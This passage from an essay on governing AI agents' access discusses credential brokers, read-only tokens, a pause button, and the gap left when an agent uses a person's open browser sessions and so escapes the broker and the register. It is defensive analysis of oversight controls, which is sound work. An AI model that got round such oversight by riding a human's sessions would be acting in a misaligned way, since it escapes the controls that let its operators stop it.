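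These observations come from practitioners, not experiments, but they fit what Claude Code's users do when permission prompts slow them down. The wholesale firm could apply the argument by measuring how long a developer needs to get a new agent running through the broker. If the developer can name the owner on a short form and get a read-only token within five minutes, the broker is nearly as convenient as a permanent key, and the developer never has to replace the token by hand. Only access to payments would need a longer review.

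All these arrangements can fail if someone gives an agent their own login. If the finance manager lets an assistant on her laptop use her open browser sessions, its requests don't go through the broker and the register doesn't list it. NIST acknowledges that services may have trouble telling such an agent from a person. The OpenID Foundation reports that some insurers' agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. To stop the assistant, the firm might have to end all the manager's sessions and lock her out too.

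This objection is right that the pause button can't stop an agent that doesn't use the broker. The firm still has some protection, because the bank requires a new signature from her phone for each large payment, whoever is using her session. Smaller payments are at risk if the bank doesn't require a signature for them. NIST recommends running local agents in a sandbox or other restricted environment, which could keep the assistant away from her sessions if she agrees to run it there.

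Services could also let agents log in on a person's behalf without receiving that person's main credentials, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy wants. NIST describes the FIDO Alliance's work on delegated credentials for consumers' agents as still in its early phases. Until services accept these credentials, sharing a login will remain the easiest way to connect an agent to many services.
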